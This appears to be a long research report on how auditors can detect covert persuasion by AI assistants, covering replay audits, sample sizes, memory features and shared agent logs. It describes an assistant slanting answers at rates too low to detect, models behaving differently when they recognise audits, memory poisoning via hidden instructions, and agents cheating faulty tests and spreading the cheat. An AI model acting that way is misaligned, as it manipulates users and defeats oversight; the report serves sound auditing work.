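People asking for advice are often unsure and may have no way to check what they hear. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of their answers with a chatbot. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right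 only 38%. Someone who buys a fitness tracker on a chatbot's advice finds out whether it works, but rarely learns whether one they rejected would have been better.

Persuasion can also affect a decision without changing the user's mind for long. A shift in opinion that fades within two months has no effect on a later election, but one that lasts ten minutes can be enough if the user acts on it immediately, for example by buying something.

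Jones and colleagues note that most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance. Few of these would give a model a chance to favor one brand of fitness tracker. A model that favored subscriptions in general would have many more chances, because the preference would affect answers about many products, much as a general political lean would affect answers about many issues.

Like the earlier studies of political persuasion, the experiments on advisers and writing assistants guaranteed that the influence would take place. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the UBI experiment for advice, with people bringing their own decisions over several weeks. The large effects show what a steered conversation can do, but without such an experiment we don't know the total effect of steering a small share of conversations.

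### When a small average could decide a vote

A small average effect can still matter if enough people experience it and the outcome is close. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum on UBI. Four million of them use the same assistant, which favours UBI, and half of these users initially oppose it. If the assistant moves 1% of the 2 million opponents, as in the hypothetical vote in the UBI experiment, 20,000 votes switch from no to yes.

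Each switched vote changes the margin by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one, so the margin changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.4% of all votes. The assistant has reversed the result if the no side would otherwise have won by 50.1% to 49.9%, a lead of 20,000 votes, but not if it would have won by 52% to 48%, a lead of 400,000.

The uncertainty is larger than the estimate: across the experiment's interval, the assistant could have gained the yes side as many as 74,000 votes or lost it as many as 32,000. The 1% figure comes from an assistant that raised UBI in 3.4% of conversations. If the effect shrinks in proportion to that rate, an assistant that raises UBI in one conversation in a thousand would switch about 600 votes, which could change the result only if the margin was less than about 1,200 votes out of 10 million.

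## What can auditors detect in the answers and in the users?

The covert assistant in the UBI experiment was much easier to detect from its answers than from its effect on users. It mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of conversations. If an ordinary assistant never mentioned UBI, an auditor would have about a 95% chance of catching the covert one by reading 90 of its conversations. The auditor would need a simple survey of more than 20,000 people to detect its effect on opinions.

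### Sampling a model that forgets the auditor

An auditor can ask a stateless model the same question about nuclear power a thousand times without making it suspicious, as a person would soon become, because each request goes to an instance that has no record of the others. Without shared memory, copies can't count the auditor's questions any more than they can count their own slanted answers. The auditor can therefore measure how often a given prompt gets a favourable answer as precisely as the budget allows, but learns nothing from this about prompts they never try.

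The auditor also needs a baseline, such as answers from an earlier version of the same model, to see what has changed. If the old version answered favourably 50% of the time and the new one does so 53% of the time, the auditor could reliably detect the difference with about 3,400 answers from each. But this comparison won't reveal a bias that both versions share. Comparing the answers with those of other companies' models may reveal it, unless those models have it too.

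All this assumes that the model treats auditors as it treats users. If it recognises audit prompts and behaves differently, collecting more answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias. Prompts taken from real users reduce this problem because they look like ordinary use.

### Replaying real conversations

In a replay, the auditor takes a stored conversation up to some point and has a model write the next reply again. The new instance has the same information as the original, since neither has any memory beyond the transcript. The auditor can replay the same conversations with two models, or with two sets of instructions, and compare the replies.

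While developing their hidden instruction, Velez and colleagues replayed participants' real conversations to measure how often it would make the assistant raise UBI. An auditor could use the same method to detect such an instruction. If the unmodified assistant raised UBI in one conversation in 200, replaying about 280 conversations with each version would detect the covert one with 80% power. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so independent auditors could notice when the chatbot starts giving more politicised replies to the same prompts.

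They also replayed 437 opening messages from covert conversations, this time instructing the model to persuade overtly. A program that predicts which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the overt ones. A company that checked only whether users would like the replies might therefore miss covert persuasion.

Replays work best one reply at a time, because if the new reply differs from the original, the user's next message may no longer make sense. Mentions of UBI are unusually easy to find, since a program can search for the phrase. If the assistant shows bias by emphasising some arguments over others, there may be no phrase to search for, and even a careful reader may be unable to identify the bias in a single answer.

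### Estimating a share without judging any one text

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* how to measure a pattern across a collection of texts without classifying any single text. They wanted to know how much of the peer review (experts' assessments of research papers) at AI conferences came from language models. They took older, human-written reviews, had a model write reviews from the same instructions, and measured how often each adjective appeared in the two sets.

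If P describes the human sentences, Q describes the model's, and α is the share that comes from the model, then the collection follows the mixture:

(1 − α)P + αQ

The estimate is the value of α that makes the observed words most probable. A simplified example with one word shows how this works. Suppose the word "intricate" appears in 1% of human reviews, 11% of the model's reviews and 2% of the collection. Then:

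α = (2 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 10%

In a collection of 1,000 reviews, 20 would contain the word, 11 written by the model and 9 by people. Anyone who used the word to accuse individual reviewers would be wrong almost half the time, but the estimate for the whole collection would still be correct.

Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences. They found no significant evidence of this in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. They tested their estimation method on mixtures with a known share of model text, and its error was less than a third that of existing detectors.

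More recent studies cover far more text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. Unlike Liang and colleagues, they ran detectors on each page, then corrected the total for the detectors' errors. Pages from before 2022 helped with this correction because almost any that a detector flagged had to be a false positive.

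Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted 38 words that language models favour, such as "delve", in 207,111 papers. They estimate that 54% of papers from 2025 were written with such assistance. The statistical uncertainty is 8 points either way, but different assumptions about the baseline could add up to 26 points. With so many papers, they know almost exactly how often these words appear, but nobody can observe the baseline, which is how often astronomers would use them today if language models had never been released.

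Researchers can check a detection method for false alarms by applying it where the correct result is zero. Saad and Ting ran neutral words such as "galaxy" through the same calculation they used for model-favoured words. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) applies Liang and colleagues' method to publications from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Methods also need updating as word use changes. In astronomy, the excess of model-favoured words more than halved between 2023 and 2026, which Saad and Ting attribute to authors learning to avoid them.

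The mixture method estimates the share of text that comes from a model, which does not measure influence on opinions. But an auditor could adapt it to an assistant's answers by using balanced answers for P and deliberately slanted ones for Q. The method would then estimate the share of slanted answers. This estimate could be badly wrong if the assistant's real slant differed from the one the auditor imitated.

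### Counting behaviour in real use

Developers can have a model read real conversations and report only totals to the researchers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated how serious the risk was in the rest.

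A severe risk of distorted beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 cases in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 such cases daily. This rate is close to that of the assistant that slants one conversation in a thousand. Developers can therefore already measure behaviour this rare if it is recognisable in a single conversation, but an answer that is merely favourable to nuclear power is not recognisable as slanted on its own.

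The 0.076% figure has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 0.004 percentage points. Mistakes by the model that rates the conversations could matter much more. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But if it wrongly rated even one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the reported cases would be false.

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to examining single conversations, so they mostly measured the risk of harm rather than what happened to users afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted. This is probably an underestimate, since someone who acts on bad advice may never return to say so. Users' ratings are a poor substitute, because users rated conversations with at least a moderate risk more favorably than average.

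Even a large sample can contain very few of the conversations an auditor needs. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 25 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. With 25 answers, an auditor could reliably detect only a lean of about 25 percentage points or more, even if they knew the baseline exactly.

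Usage in an ordinary week is also a poor guide to usage during an election. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the September sample. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. An audit that covered only famous candidates would miss the questions on which users relied most on the assistant's judgement.

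### Random assignment and held-out users

To find out whether slanted answers change anyone's mind, an auditor has to study people, ideally in a randomised trial. A company can run one in its own product by keeping a held-out group, a random sample of users who do not receive a new model or feature.

Research on advertising shows why the random choice matters. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives an example in which showing someone an ad costs half a cent and each extra customer brings $30 in profit, so the ad pays for itself if it wins over one person in 6,000. Suppose it does, but the advertiser shows it to people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than others. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't would then give a difference about 600 times the ad's true effect. Comparing people who choose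 to use an assistant with people who avoid it could be misleading for the same reason.

Random assignment removes this bias but not the noise. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with US retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on advertising was over 100 percentage points wide, which is more than the gap between a 50% loss and a 50% profit.

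This is because people's spending varies enormously. In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, a 25% return requires the ads to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales are $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, so the effect is only 0.0047 standard deviations. An experiment with 2 million people has about a 95% chance of detecting it, but one with 200,000 people has only a 26% chance.

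Following users for longer may not help auditors detect influence. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) explains that if an ad's effect fades, a longer study adds noise faster than it adds effect. A survey that measures opinions at a single moment does not accumulate noise this way, but a fading effect still becomes harder to detect the longer the auditor waits.

### How many people each measure needs

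Suppose an auditor compares two equal groups on an outcome that differs by d standard deviations. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² / d² ≈ 12.4 / d²

This again assumes a one-sided false-positive rate of 5% and 80% power. It also assumes that the auditor knows nothing about the participants beforehand.

| Outcome | Effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
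| Sales after a profitable ad campaign | 0.0047 SD | about 570,000 |
| Opinion on UBI after eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 SD | about 10,700 |
| Rating of "trying to persuade" after the same eight weeks | 0.128 SD | about 750 |
| Opinion on UBI after one overt conversation | 0.36 SD | about 95 |

By this measure, asking users whether the assistant seems to be trying to persuade them takes about a fourteenth as many people as asking for their opinion on UBI. It also works when the auditor doesn't know which subject to ask about. However, the auditor can't tell from a rise in suspicion which subject is involved or whether anyone's opinion has changed.

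The advantage shrinks if the auditor can ask people's opinions both before and after the experiment. Most differences in opinion exist from the start, and the auditor can subtract much of them. The main comparison in the UBI experiment involved 1,154 people from the covert group and 1,412 others. Without adjustment, the standard error would have been about 0.040 SD, but Velez and colleagues report 0.018, most likely because they adjusted for earlier answers. With that precision, about 2,200 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect on opinion.

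The suspicion questions show no such gain. Their standard error of 0.046 is about what the group sizes alone would produce. So in practice a survey about suspicion might need a third as many people as one about opinions, rather than a fourteenth.

### Searching a thousand subjects at once

Auditors can test a single subject, such as UBI, if they suspect a bias about it, but they have to test many if they suspect only that the assistant favours something. At the 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 subjects without any bias would give false positives.

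To keep the chance of even one false positive to about 5%, the auditor can divide the 5% among the subjects and test each one at the 0.005% level. This raises z_a from 1.645 to 3.891, and the sample for each subject grows by a factor of:

(3.891 + 0.842)² / (1.645 + 0.842)² ≈ 3.6

This increase is fairly small for a search a thousand times as wide. With no earlier answers to adjust for, the wider search would need about 39,000 people in each group, instead of 10,700, to detect the covert effect on UBI opinion.

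The larger burden is collecting data on every subject. Detecting a 1-point lean would take about 56,000 answers per subject, or 56 million for all 1,000 subjects. People won't answer 1,000 questions in a survey, and if each person answers 20, the auditor needs 50 times as many people, or almost 2 million in each group.

Searching in two steps reduces the number of answers needed from 56 million to about 24 million. The auditor first collects 21,400 answers on each subject and tests at the 5% level, which gives a 90% chance of flagging a real 1-point lean but also flags about 50 unbiased subjects. The auditor then collects about 48,000 new answers on each flagged subject and tests at the 0.1% level, again with a 90% chance of detecting a real lean. Together, the two steps detect the lean 81% of the time. The second step needs new answers because the old ones would reproduce the chance results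 that got unbiased subjects flagged, but a stateless model can supply as many as the auditor wants.

The auditor can also use the answers to decide what to ask users. If the search finds a lean on only two subjects, the auditor can focus a survey of users on those.

### When every assistant shares the bias

A control group can reveal an influence only if it was not exposed to that influence. In the UBI experiment, both groups used the same two models, so the comparison measured only what the hidden instruction added. If training had made both models favour UBI, both groups would have been exposed to that bias, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

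The same thing could happen across a whole industry. If every popular assistant favoured nuclear power, perhaps because they all learned from similar texts, comparing one company's users with another's would not reveal this influence. People who never use an assistant could be influenced too, because they read web pages and messages that one helped to write and talk to people who use one.

If such a control group receives 40% of the influence that users do, the measured difference is 60% of the true effect, and the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many people (1/0.6²) to detect it. If the control group receives as much influence as users do, no sample is large enough to detect the effect.

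Studies of writing already have trouble distinguishing text that a model wrote from text by people who have picked up the model's style. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cannot separate the two, and its results for 2026 also depend heavily on the method. Two calculations give minimum shares of 16% and 33%, while a third, which makes a stronger assumption, gives 72%.

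One response is to compare places with different amounts of exposure to language models. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, points out that earlier studies each estimated a baseline for one large collection of text, and that none made this comparison or looked at a place that had forbidden model text. If assistants are shifting opinion on nuclear power, the shift should be larger where people use them more. Such a comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because places with more users may differ in other ways.

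Researchers can also create the missing control group. They could pay randomly chosen people to stop using assistants for two months, although these people would still meet AI-written text elsewhere. Or they could randomly give some people an assistant instructed to treat nuclear power as evenly as possible, and others the ordinary version. Velez and colleagues' platform shows that people will use a research assistant for weeks. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as even treatment. Auditors can check factual claims, such as how many people a reactor accident killed, against records without a control group.

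### Who can run these tests

No group has easy access to everything an auditor would want:

| Group | What it can examine | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The weights, output probabilities and real conversations, and random assignment of users to models | Users' opinions and behaviour outside the product |
| Outside auditors | New answers from models that are open to the public | Real conversations to replay or count |
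| Academic researchers | Volunteers' opinions before and after using an assistant | Large samples of ordinary users |
| Users | Their own conversations | Other people's conversations, and any way of knowing what they would have thought otherwise |

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs". It describes a trial in which the company let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced models) each study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and received only categories and totals. They were free to publish results that Anthropic might not like.

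A search for low-rate influence would need more than this trial provided. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the trial left out data from business customers and from programmers who build on Claude. Each study drew its own sample, so researchers could not follow the same users over time. To protect privacy, the system also drops any category with too few conversations or users. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a slant that appeared in one in 1,000 would occur about 250 times and might be kept under this rule, but one that appeared in one in 100,000 would occur two or three times and would almost certainly be dropped.

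Nobody can read the underlying conversations, so mistakes in the categories are hard to catch. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The company removed the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that the wording had made them misleading. Claude may also miss its own bias when auditing for it. If Claude favours nuclear power, for example, it may rate slanted answers on the subject as balanced. A model from another company would be a useful check if it did not share that bias.

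The trial did include one design that would suit an audit of influence. METR's sample covered periods before and after the release of a new Claude model, so the two could be compared. Outsiders can also work with totals Anthropic has published. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used them to show that Americans who discuss politics with Claude mostly get information, not recommendations. But this is weak evidence of whether the information is slanted.

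Users could provide some of the missing data by sharing their conversations with researchers and answering surveys over several months. Researchers could then compare what an assistant told each person with how that person's opinions changed. Volunteers would not be typical of all users, and without random assignment the comparison could not prove that the assistant caused the change. But researchers would have real conversations to replay and would not need a developer's permission to use them.

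## What does memory of past conversations change?

Memory features let the instances that serve one user share information. An assistant can use these features to treat that user consistently for months, but the stored memories don't include how often other copies have slanted their answers to other people.

### How one conversation reaches the next instance

A memory feature stores text about the user and adds some of it to the input of later instances. The model's weights don't change, and each new instance is still stateless. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual steps: the system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the user returns, and writes them into the new instance's prompt.

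ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. At first it wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on many past chats without needing a request. A much more capable version followed in June 2026, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*. This version also revises notes as time passes, so a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a record of a past trip after July.

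ChatGPT searches this material only when doing so is likely to help with a reply. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the material can also include uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

Claude takes notes during a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these notes as a list of short files, one per topic. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date. Some business accounts still use an older version, which condenses conversations every 24 hours. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects, including politics, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

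Gemini also learns from past conversations, a setting that is on by default according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. In November 2026, Google began showing users a summary of what Gemini has stored (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*).

| Product | What the user can see | How to switch memory off |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that the user can correct, and the sources behind some replies | Turn memory off, or start an unpersonalised temporary chat |
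| Claude | A list of topics, which the user can read, edit or delete | Pause memory, or reset it and lose everything |
| Gemini | A summary by category, with a history of changes | Turn memory off, or switch personalisation off for one chat |

### One person's history is not a total

Suppose a copy of the assistant that favours nuclear power remembered everything earlier copies had told one user. Those memories would cover 520 of the year's 5.2 billion conversations, or one in ten million. The copy could avoid repeating itself with this user, but it would still lack nearly all the information it needs to choose a safe rate, such as how many answers an auditor pools.

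A quota for each user would not solve this. If every user had one slanted conversation a year, an increase from 10 million to 100 million users would raise the total tenfold. Under the square-root law, the safe total would rise only about threefold, and no copy could tell from one person's notes how many users there were.

The notes also do little to help copies track their total influence, because the companies designed them to hold the user's projects and preferences, and they include no tally of the assistant's slanted answers. If a copy added such a tally, the user might find it. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats, so a copy could read what earlier copies told the same user, but not what they told anyone else.

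Training provides a slower link between users. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. Something one person said could therefore eventually affect the copies that serve everyone. But the company controls this route, and it doesn't give a copy a running count of slanted answers either. (Agents that share files with each other are a separate case.)

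### Does memory make a person easier to influence?

With memory, an assistant could return to the same argument over several months and fit it to the person. It might mention cheap electricity to someone who has complained about bills, and emissions to someone who worries about the climate. The evidence that such tailoring works is mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies, one of which found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. Another found that personalising political arguments had only a small effect compared with other factors, such as the model's size and training.

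Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran a five-day trial of memory itself. Each day, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes asking a chatbot for advice about relationships. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions:

- The control version kept nothing between sessions.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, updated at the end of each day.
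- The survey version received a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had completed beforehand.

People rated the memory version 0.67 SD more personal than the control version. But memory had no detectable effect on how close they felt to the chatbot, how useful they found it, or how many of its impossible suggestions they accepted in a final task. Closeness and perceived usefulness rose over the five days in all three groups, so repeated use seems to matter more than memory.

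A few differences did appear in exploratory analyses, which the researchers did not correct for the number of outcomes they tested. People in the memory group accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions (by 0.17 SD). The number of personal details they revealed also grew faster, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 in the control group. If this second result holds up, memory would lead people to reveal more, which would give the chatbot more to remember.

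After the first session, people in the memory group were 0.35 SD less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group, although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The memory version already had extra instructions on how to personalise its replies, which Akbulut and colleagues note may explain the gap. A fair test of memory has to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

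The chatbot in this trial was not trying to change anyone's opinion, so the trial doesn't show whether memory would help a persuasive assistant. The trial was also too small to detect subtle effects. With about 330 people per group, a simple comparison reliably detects only differences of about 0.19 SD or more, which is more than five times the effect of covert persuasion in the UBI experiment.

A model may also fail to use what it has stored. In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), 40 people kept a diary with a chatbot for four months. When the model had every earlier conversation in its input, it correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about them. But when users alluded to the same facts in conversation, its replies mentioned only 7.9% of them. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is fairly small, but *MemUse* found a similar gap in stronger models. The gap suggests that influence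 tailored to a user's past conversations would be patchy, though a remembered fact could still affect a reply without appearing in it.

### Agreeing with what the user said before

The clearest effect of memory so far is that it can make models agree with users too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, about 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this material in the prompt, and had another model judge whether each reply found any fault with the user.

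A condensed memory profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics. Participants judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had understood their politics at least fairly well in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. A model's explanations reflected participants' views more closely when it had understood their politics, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

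Sycophancy based on memory is easy to miss in an average. Suppose memory makes the assistant favour nuclear power with its supporters and oppose it with its critics. If the two groups are equally large, the share of favourable answers stays at 50%, although every user hears their own opinion repeated. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare each answer with the recipient's views. Sycophancy also works against a policy of promoting one view, because it pulls the answers to half of these users away from that view.

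Condensing a conversation into notes can itself cause errors. Bensal and colleagues, from the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then later asked a model a question that the misconception affects. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer.

On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases when it could see the whole earlier conversation. When it saw notes from one of three commercial memory systems instead, it switched in 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2% of cases, depending on the system. The increase was much smaller on science and medical questions, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

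This is probably because the notes keep what the user claimed and drop the assistant's correction. In another comparison on moral dilemmas, one system's rate was 42.1% when the assistant had objected but the user had not conceded, and 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. These systems are tools that other companies build into their products, so the figures may not apply to the built-in memory of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

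The same process could distort answers about nuclear power even if the model's weights had no bias on the subject. A user might repeat a false claim about a reactor accident, and the assistant might correct it but save only the claim in its notes. An auditor who tests the assistant from a new account would miss this, because a new account has no notes. Audits therefore need prompts that include realistic memories, ideally from volunteers.

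### When a user's conversations stop being independent

Once notes carry over, a slant in one conversation can make similar slants more likely in the same user's later ones. The auditor then needs more conversations, for the same reason as with repeated answers to one prompt. (A user's conversations were never fully independent, because a person tends to ask similar questions in similar words.) If the auditor pools m conversations from each user, and any two from the same user have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the pooled estimate grows by a factor of:

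1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same user, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9. Detecting a 1-point lean then takes about 91,000 answers from 1,830 users, instead of 15,500 independent answers.

With only five conversations per user, about 21,700 answers from 4,340 users are enough. Collecting more conversations per user reduces the number of users the auditor needs, but at this correlation never below 1,550.

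Dependence between a user's conversations makes a hidden bias harder to detect, but an auditor can still detect it here. If the auditor sees all 520 of each user's yearly conversations, this dependence inflates the variance by a factor of 52.9. The detection threshold rises with the square root of that factor, from 180,000 slanted conversations a year to about 1.3 million. The assistant's 5.2 million slanted conversations are still about four times that threshold.

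Memory could also concentrate the slant on certain people. Suppose those 5.2 million conversations all went to 100,000 users who often discuss energy, 52 each. The average over all users would not change, but each of these users' histories would contain a repeated pattern instead of a single odd answer. They would make up 1% of users, so a random sample of 300 users would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

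### Comparing memory on with memory off

Because users can switch memory off, researchers can measure what it adds by randomly assigning people to have it on or off.

Users can already run a small version of the test. Google lets them regenerate a personalised Gemini reply without personalisation, and ChatGPT's temporary chats can ignore existing memories. A researcher could collect thousands of these paired replies. Each comparison should start in a new chat, because if a user switches personalisation off partway through, Gemini can still draw on the earlier part of that chat, which memory may have shaped.

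Researchers can also randomize by conversation instead of by person, as Sumida and colleagues did. They gave each of 1,872 diary sessions one of seven kinds of memory, from a bare summary to the full record, so the same person used different kinds on different days. None of the richer kinds changed users' satisfaction by as much as 0.06 SD compared with the summary alone. But only about 180 sessions per kind remained after exclusions, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 SD. Every kind included a summary, so the study had no condition without memory.

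Switching memory on or off by conversation rather than by user can make a test much more sensitive, because each user serves as their own baseline. Suppose 1,000 users have 50 conversations each, with a correlation of 0.1 between conversations by the same user. If researchers switch memory off for half of the users, they can reliably detect a difference of about 2.7 points in the share of favourable answers. If they switch it off for half of each user's conversations, they can detect about 1.1 points. This assumes that the correlation comes from users' habits, which are the same in both settings and therefore cancel out. Any correlation created by memory would not cancel.

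Switching memory on and off for the same person works better for testing the model's answers than for testing the user's opinions. If a conversation with memory on changes someone's mind, the change carries over into the next conversation with memory off. To measure opinions, researchers should therefore assign each person to one setting for the whole trial. Neither design would reveal a bias in the model's weights, because the bias is present in both settings.

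### What stored notes can show, and who wrote them

An assistant that keeps notes about its users leaves evidence that a stateless one does not. A user might read in the notes that they support nuclear power when they have never said so. With users' permission, an auditor could compare thousands of notes with the conversations behind them and count how often the meaning had shifted in one direction.

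This record has gaps. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. ChatGPT and Claude can also keep notes from a conversation after the user deletes it, so an auditor may find a note with no conversation to check it against.

Biased notes can also come from sources other than the model. Outsiders have planted false memories in assistants, for instance by hiding instructions in text that the assistant read for a user. Gemini can import a summary of the user written by another company's assistant, along with any slant in it.

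An auditor can narrow down the cause of a slant by changing one thing at a time. If the slant disappears when the auditor removes the notes, the notes were involved. If a different model also gives slanted answers with the same notes, their content is probably the cause. If the slant remains without any notes, it more likely comes from the weights or the operator's instructions.

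## What do agent logs and shared files change?

AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks, often read and write the same files. These files can connect many more copies than a memory feature, which serves one user. Logs of the agents' work give auditors evidence that finished answers lack, but any later agent that can open the logs also has a record of what other copies did.

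### What an agent log contains

An agent log records what an agent read, wrote and did during a task. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls (such as a web search or file edit), model versions and errors. Some also include the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

Suppose the assistant that favours nuclear power also writes energy briefings for companies as an agent. The log of one briefing might show that the assistant opened six reports and left out the one most critical of nuclear power. The client sees only the finished briefing, so it cannot tell that a report was left out.

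The software around an agent writes its log automatically, while agents or people choose what to put in shared files, message boards and tickets (entries in a work-tracking system), which they write for others to read. But who can read a record matters more than its format. If a company keeps its logs in a folder that its agents can open, the logs also work as a message board, even if no agent meant to leave a message.

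### Agents that see each other's work

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effects of such a record in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were told not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

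In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. The file usually marked each submission as accepted or rejected. The table shows results from several experiments with one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A record of teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A record with a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
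| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so teammates' cheats were not the only cause. They did so mostly because their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds.

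Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

These experiments involved no human users, and their results may not carry over to persuasion. A cheat lets an agent solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, and the record shows that it worked. A slanted briefing offers a later agent no such advantage unless the record marks it as a success, for example because the client liked it. The experiments are still relevant to auditors because the weights were the same whether agents worked alone or in teams. Tests of isolated copies can therefore miss behaviour that appears when copies read each other's work.

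### What survives in shared notes

Examples of cheating had much less effect once they were no longer in the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

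Ideas written to be passed on can last longer. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted such ideas in agents that lost their context between sessions and relied on files for continuity. Some ideas reached agents many steps away, but the content of the ideas often changed. For example, a message about America's technological dominance became a remark about the hardware and operating system that the agents ran on. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave nearly complete protection, and the researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

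An assistant's bias about nuclear power could likewise lose its direction as it passed through other agents' notes. Some of the assistant's influence would then cancel out or promote something else.

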